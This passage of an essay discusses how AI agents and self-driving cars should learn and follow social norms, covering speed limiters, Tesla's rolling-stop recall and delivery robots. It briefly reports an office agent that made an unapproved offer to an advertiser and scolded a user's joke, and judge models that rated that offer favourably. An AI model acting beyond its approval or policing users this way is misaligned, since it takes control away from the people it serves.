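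Hadfield's approach therefore also calls for institutions that AI agents can consult and that answer as quickly as the agents work. The essay argues that building fixed values or rules into an agent will almost surely fail, because norms keep changing. In an office, such an institution might be a service that an agent asks, "May I offer this slot to the advertiser?" The service would either give a binding answer based on earlier decisions or pass the question to the sales manager and record her reply for next time.

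The simulated newcomers described earlier learned norms mainly from what others did and avoided. Learning from disapproval could be faster, but only if people show it. Some of Team Agent's users began to ignore it, and others moved to private chats. To the agent, this would look much like an ordinary drop in activity. Disapproval can also come too late, as it would have for the offer to the advertiser.

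Asking first would prevent that, but only if the agent realises that it should ask. Barres and colleagues had five models judge the two workdays on which GPT-6.2 Astra made the unapproved offer, without showing them the list of checks. The models rated the agent's handling of the day as good in all 30 readings, and 19 of their explanations described the offer favourably. A firm would therefore have to require the agent to ask before certain actions, such as promising something to a customer. This is also a written rule, but it is short and leaves the sales manager her discretion.

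The essay also proposes that agents help enforce norms, but Team Agent's users disagreed about whether it should. After a lead publicly told it to stop talking, the agent privately asked the lead to give such feedback in private, which impressed one participant. But when it objected to the tone of a sarcastic joke, another participant was alarmed, and a third felt she had to be positive all the time or the agent would complain. A firm could avoid much of this discomfort by letting agents refuse to break norms themselves but leaving it to people to correct their colleagues.

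## Ethical arguments and evidence on who bears the costs

A change that makes a street safer on average can still put some people in more danger. It can also make people give up a harmless habit, or come from a company or minister they never chose. Whether the change is fair therefore depends separately on who bears the risk, who has to change, and who decides.

### Habits that cars shouldn't copy

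The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids think the debate about mixed traffic has focused too much on making self-driving cars drive like people. A consultant to a Dutch government project, for example, suggested "naughty software" that breaks the rules where many drivers break them. Nyholm and Smids object that some of these habits are wrong. Speeding exposes other people to more risk than the public has accepted through its laws, so a car shouldn't speed just because the drivers around it do.

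One proposal for cases where human and robotic driving differ is to adjust the worse of the two to match the better, judged by both morality and law. This works well for speeding. It is harder to apply where a habit is illegal but mostly harmless, such as crossing a solid line on an empty street to get round a parked van.

### Limiting human drivers

Slowing human drivers down is another way to reduce the mismatch between people who speed and self-driving cars that don't. Nyholm and Smids suggest fitting ordinary cars with speed limiters, alcohol locks and collision warnings, and want policymakers to consider this as seriously as reprogramming self-driving cars. The European Union has partly adopted this approach. Since July 2024, it has required new cars to have a system that warns drivers who exceed the speed limit or slows the car, though drivers can override it.

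One objection to speed limiters is that they take away drivers' freedom. A Canadian truck driver made this argument in court after the authorities ordered him to use one. Another objection is that limiters undermine dignity, which the legal theorists Henry Hart and Albert Sachs, and later Jeremy Waldron, saw partly in people's ability to apply the law to themselves. A driver whose car can't exceed 30 has no chance to do that.

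Nyholm and Smids reply that nobody has a legal or moral freedom to drive dangerously, so a limiter removes only the physical ability to do it. This seems right for ordinary speeding, but a limiter with the wrong speed limit in its map could prevent lawful driving, and a driver may occasionally need to accelerate to avoid a crash. Ontario's Court of Appeal accepted this last point in the truck driver's case in 2015, but upheld the law.

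The reply also applies only to habits that are already wrong. Crossing a quiet street without a radio tag is not wrong, so requiring tags would take away a real freedom.

They answer the dignity objection by arguing that safety and mutual respect matter more in traffic than the chance to choose whether to obey, and that drivers would still have plenty of other rules to apply for themselves. They add that protection from death and injury is part of a dignified life. This last point is the most persuasive, because the objection considers only the driver's dignity, not that of the person she might hit. The point about other rules gets weaker with each new device, so it can justify a speed limiter more easily than a car that makes most of the driver's decisions.

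### Is there a duty to switch?

Their third reply is that a safer alternative changes what drivers owe to others. If automated driving proves much safer, people who still drive themselves should switch or take extra precautions, such as accepting a limiter.

How demanding this duty is depends on how much safer the alternative is. If the gap between human drivers and Waymo in the insurance institute's comparison applied to someone who drives 10,000 miles a year, she would avoid about one crash every 36 years by switching. That adds up to many crashes across a country, but the benefit to one driver is small, especially if she is always sober and attentive.

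Nyholm and Smids accept elsewhere that it is unfair to require what people can't do, such as taking over from an automated car a moment before a crash. By the same reasoning, nobody can have a duty to switch to robotaxis if their town has none or they can't afford the fares. This objection doesn't apply to the duty to take extra care, since almost anyone can slow down. But if lawmakers require limiters partly so that self-driving cars run more smoothly, there is a good case for the companies paying some of the cost.

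The argument doesn't extend to pedestrians. They put others in little danger, so a safer kind of car gives them no new duty to walk differently.

### Traffic laws as costs

In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, the engineers Gerdes and Thornton argue for bending traffic rules. They observe that drivers roll through stop signs, go slightly over the speed limit on highways, and cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked car. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other cars to stop completely. If self-driving cars apply the law rigidly and hold up traffic, the public may not accept them.

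Their software would treat avoiding collisions as a firm constraint, giving priority to pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects. It would treat most traffic laws as costs to weigh against delay. In one simulation, an obstacle blocks the car's lane. If the lane boundaries are constraints, the car stops and adds to the obstruction, as the 23 Waymos did in San Francisco. If they are costs, the car can pass when the oncoming lane is clear. If it can't see far enough ahead, it can use the shoulder when that is safe.

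Suppose a car is programmed with a penalty of 1 for each second of delay and 120 for crossing the line. It then passes a parked van if it would otherwise wait more than two minutes, which seems sensible. But driving a kilometre at 44 km/h instead of 30 saves about 38 seconds, so the same car will speed unless the penalty for speeding on that stretch is above 38. Passing the van also helps everyone stuck behind the car, whereas speeding saves the passengers time by putting pedestrians at greater risk.

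A programmer could set the penalty for speeding so high that the car never speeds, but justifying the number is hard. Gerdes and Thornton describe drivers as balancing a faster trip against the chance and cost of a ticket. However, a ticket reflects how strictly the police enforce the limit, which is a poor measure of the danger speeding poses to a child. One advantage of explicit penalties, as Gerdes and Thornton point out, is that regulators and road users can discuss them. By contrast, a car trained only to imitate drivers may contain no number that anyone can inspect.

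Gerdes later took a stricter position. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he says a car should break a traffic law only when necessary to avoid a collision, and rejects the idea that it should speed because people do. Taken literally, this would keep the car behind the van, since it can avoid a collision by waiting. But Gerdes also looks to court decisions on what the law requires, so a car in Germany could use the exception that judges have made for parked vehicles. Lawmakers elsewhere could write a similar exception. This would be slower than changing one company's software, but it would apply to everyone and people could debate it in public.

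### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla gave its cars one of the habits that Gerdes and Thornton describe. In October 2020 it sent a "rolling stop" function to a limited group of people testing Full Self-Driving, a system that steers the car while a person supervises. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph, but only if the driver had the function switched on, every road into the intersection had a limit of 30 mph or less, and the car had a good view and detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

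Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022, then recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function. It knew of no crashes or injuries. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022).

The function is a good test of the argument because its many conditions made it a fairly careful way to bend a rule. But it didn't solve the coordination problem that Google's cars had. Those cars got stuck because other drivers kept moving, and a Tesla still came to a full stop if it detected a moving car nearby. The function mostly saved a second or two when there was nobody to coordinate with.

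When the car rolled through a stop sign, the risk fell on anyone it had failed to detect. A full stop gives the cameras more time to pick up a child stepping out from behind a parked car, and gives the child more time to see the car. The lack of known crashes is only weak evidence of safety, because the function began with a small group of testers. It isn't evidence of harm either, and many of those testers might have rolled through the same stop signs themselves.

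Nyholm and Smids have the better argument on fairness. Stopping barely inconveniences the people in the car, and other people would bear most of the risk if it didn't stop. Waiting behind a parked van is different because it can hold up a whole street, and a car with a clear view adds little risk by passing.

Incomplete stops came up again in February 2023, when Tesla recalled 362,758 cars. Their software also drove straight on from turn-only lanes and didn't always follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023). In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas. *Federal probe of Tesla self-driving system after reports of crashes* (Condon and Ott, 2025) describes 58 incidents, including cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. These were probably errors rather than learned customs, since drivers don't normally accept either. But software that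 can miss a red light can't be relied on to decide when it is safe to ignore a stop sign.

### Whose habits a car learns

A habit that works in one place may be wrong in another. newmobility.news' *Flanders allows Tesla’s FSD Supervised on public roads (update)* (2026) reports that Swedish and Finnish officials criticised Tesla for relying heavily on training data from California. European roads are often narrower, and Nordic roads can be covered in snow for months.

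*Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), by the Belgian non-profit johanna.be, reports that in a Brussels test, Tesla's system exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches tested, averaging 44 km/h on those stretches. Johanna.be cites a World Health Organization estimate that a pedestrian is nearly six times as likely to die if hit at 44 km/h as at 30. In residential zones with a 20 km/h limit, the system drove too fast in 42% of cases.

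FSD did worst on cycle streets, where it repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists even though Belgian law forbids cars to do so. It also failed to show the correct speed limit on any of the six cycle streets tested, according to Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*. Otherwise, it was usually cautious and courteous to cyclists and pedestrians, and often gave way to them. Its general courtesy seems to have carried over to Brussels better than its ability to follow local rules.

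Californian training data may explain the trouble on cycle streets, but they don't easily explain the speeding. In many cases the car correctly recognised the 30 km/h sign but reported a limit of 50 to the driver. That looks more like a fault in how the software combines information than a habit learned from Californian drivers. More Belgian driving data wouldn't necessarily fix it, and might even reinforce the speeding if Belgian drivers also exceed the limit.

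Data can also leave out people who move in unusual ways. In 2018 Jutta Treviranus, who directs an inclusive design centre in Toronto, described testing software for automated vehicles on footage of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The software would have driven into her. After its developers added more examples of wheelchair users, it made the same error with greater confidence, presumably because most of those users moved forwards. This is one person's account of early software, but it shows why adding data about typical people can make a system worse at handling unusual ones.

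Children may be at a disadvantage too. In 2023, Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight programs that detect pedestrians in images and found that the programs missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. These were research programs, and robotaxis also use other sensors, so the gap on the road may be much smaller. But children also depend most on drivers being prepared for unexpected behavior.

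Even if a car detects everyone, it may rely on signals that some people can't give or see. A blind pedestrian can't meet a driver's eye or see a light on the front of a car. Someone who walks slowly may pause at the kerb because she needs time, and a car that goes whenever a pedestrian pauses would take her turn.

### Robots on the pavement

People on a crowded pavement turn a shoulder, slow down or step into a doorway, usually without thinking about it. Delivery robots have to fit in with this, and McClure complains that they too often don't understand the rules (*The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, 2026). In early September 2026, for example, a runner in Chicago filmed several robots from the company Coco blocking a pavement (ABC7 Chicago, *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026).

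A runner can usually step into the road to get around a robot on the pavement, but a wheelchair user may be able to do that only where the kerb drops. On a pavement 1.5 metres wide, a robot that takes up 60 centimetres would leave 90 centimetres, which is just about enough for most wheelchairs. If two of these robots stopped side by side, only 30 centimetres would be left and the wheelchair user would have to turn back.

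A stationary robot can also be dangerous. In Pittsburgh in 2019, Emily Ackerman, a student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when a delivery robot on the far side blocked the ramp to the pavement. She was still in the road when the lights changed. The robot was apparently waiting to cross, so stopping was cautious from an engineer's point of view, but it put her in danger. The University of Pittsburgh suspended the trial after she complained.

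Two incidents are too few to establish how often robots block people, but they suggest what a city should require, such as keeping ramps clear and limiting how many robots can wait together. San Francisco went further in 2017 by restricting robots to testing in a few areas, with at most three per company and a person close by. Strict limits protect people on foot but delay a service that could help disabled people who have trouble getting to the shops.

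### Changes that help other people too

Changes made for machines can also benefit people who never use them. Delivery robots, like wheelchair users, need smooth pavements and dropped kerbs. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) describes cities exploring whether the robots could provide data or revenue for improvements. A robot that records every broken slab on its route might help a city decide what to repair first. But residents gain little if the city widens a pavement and then lets robots fill the extra space.

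A search button on a website may show only a magnifying glass. If the button has no label, a blind visitor's *screen reader*, a program that reads pages aloud, can't name it. The site's developer can add the hidden label "Search" and mark the picture as a button. Browsing agents can use the same labels, and OpenAI advises site owners to add them so that its agent can understand their pages. Owners who ignored blind customers for years may now add labels to attract agents.

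This benefit depends on agents and people using the same page. If the owner builds a separate interface for agents, the button may stay unlabelled. The owner could also fill the hidden labels with sales messages aimed at agents, which blind visitors would have to listen to. Good labels have to describe what a sighted person sees.

### Who pays and who loses access

Many redesigns have no such side benefit, and some of the burden falls on people who didn't ask for them. Small changes can make some redesigns fairer.

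| Redesign | Who may lose | A fairer version |
|---|---|---|
| A lane for self-driving cars | People who drive themselves, especially while self-driving cars are rare | Open the lane to buses, and reserve it only once enough cars can use it |
| Radio tags that help cars detect pedestrians | People without a tag, or with a flat battery | Approve only cars that are safe around people with no tag |
| A booking channel for agents | People who use no agent | Offer the same prices and places by web page and phone |
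| Payment for each page an AI crawler copies | Small publishers that AI companies can do without | Let small publishers bargain together |

A booking channel can be unfair even if it is open to everyone. Suppose a restaurant releases 20 tables at ten o'clock and agents book all of them within a second. Someone who phones a minute later has done nothing wrong but has no chance of a table. The restaurant could hold back five tables for callers or draw lots among everyone who asks before noon.

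Small publishers can lose whether they allow AI crawlers, charge them or block them. Crawlers already add to their costs and send few readers back. If a small publisher charges for access, an AI company may use another site instead, while a large newspaper can negotiate its own deal. Blocking crawlers saves bandwidth but may make the publisher harder to find as more people search through agents.

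With supervised systems such as Tesla's, the driver is held responsible for the machine's mistakes. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* reports that owners have been ticketed for speeding while the system was driving. A ticket is reasonable if the driver chose a higher speed, but much less so if the car displayed a limit of 50 when it was 30. The driver should watch for signs and correct the system, but displaying the wrong limit makes that harder.

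### Who decides

Tesla's expansion in Europe shows how officials in one place can make decisions that affect people in another. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's self-driving system in April 2026 after testing it for more than 18 months. RDW argues that the system improves road safety when drivers use it correctly. A Flemish minister then approved it for Belgium, only a month after tests there began, according to Belga News Agency's *Belgium approves Tesla self-driving technology for public roads*. She relied largely on the Dutch data. Her approval also applied in Brussels, which has its own regional government.

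Countries disagree about whether Tesla's supervised self-driving system should be allowed to speed. In Europe, Tesla lets drivers set a margin above the legal limit. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) reports that the Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against EU-wide approval unless Tesla removed this option. Danish and Estonian officials answered that the driver is responsible. Holding the driver responsible determines who pays the fine, but it does not change the danger to pedestrians.

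ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says EU countries may vote on 15 December. Approval needs 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population, so people in a country that votes no could still have to share the road with the system. If the vote fails, the Dutch approval lapses after six months and the national approvals based on it end too.

California made a similar choice about robotaxis in August 2023, when its Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise offer paid driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, partly because robotaxis had got in the way of fire crews. The commission heard hours of public comments, but the city could not veto the decision. A single state rule spares companies from satisfying every town separately, but it gives less weight to the people who live where the cars drive.

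Surveys with good questions can show what people want before anyone decides. In a British survey of about 4,800 people by Jack Stilgoe and colleagues, 87% agreed that "it must be clear to other road users if a vehicle is driving itself", but only 44% of a smaller group of experts did. Yet Belga News Agency notes that drivers in Belgium can't tell which Teslas are driving themselves.

People can agree with a statement like that without giving anything up, and this one didn't mention that a label might encourage people to cut in front of the car. Some experts may have had this in mind. A better survey would describe both effects and ask people to choose. It would also report the answers of cyclists, disabled people and non-drivers separately, because the overall result can hide what these groups want when a large majority of respondents are drivers.

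Tennant and colleagues warn that specialists often settle such questions in the language of technical standards, and they call for a more democratic debate. The long dispute over jaywalking is a reason to have that debate before new habits form. But public meetings can favour whoever has the time and money to attend, often companies. Toronto gave disabled residents a more direct say through its accessibility advisory committee, which asked the city to keep delivery robots off the pavements. The council banned them in December 2021.
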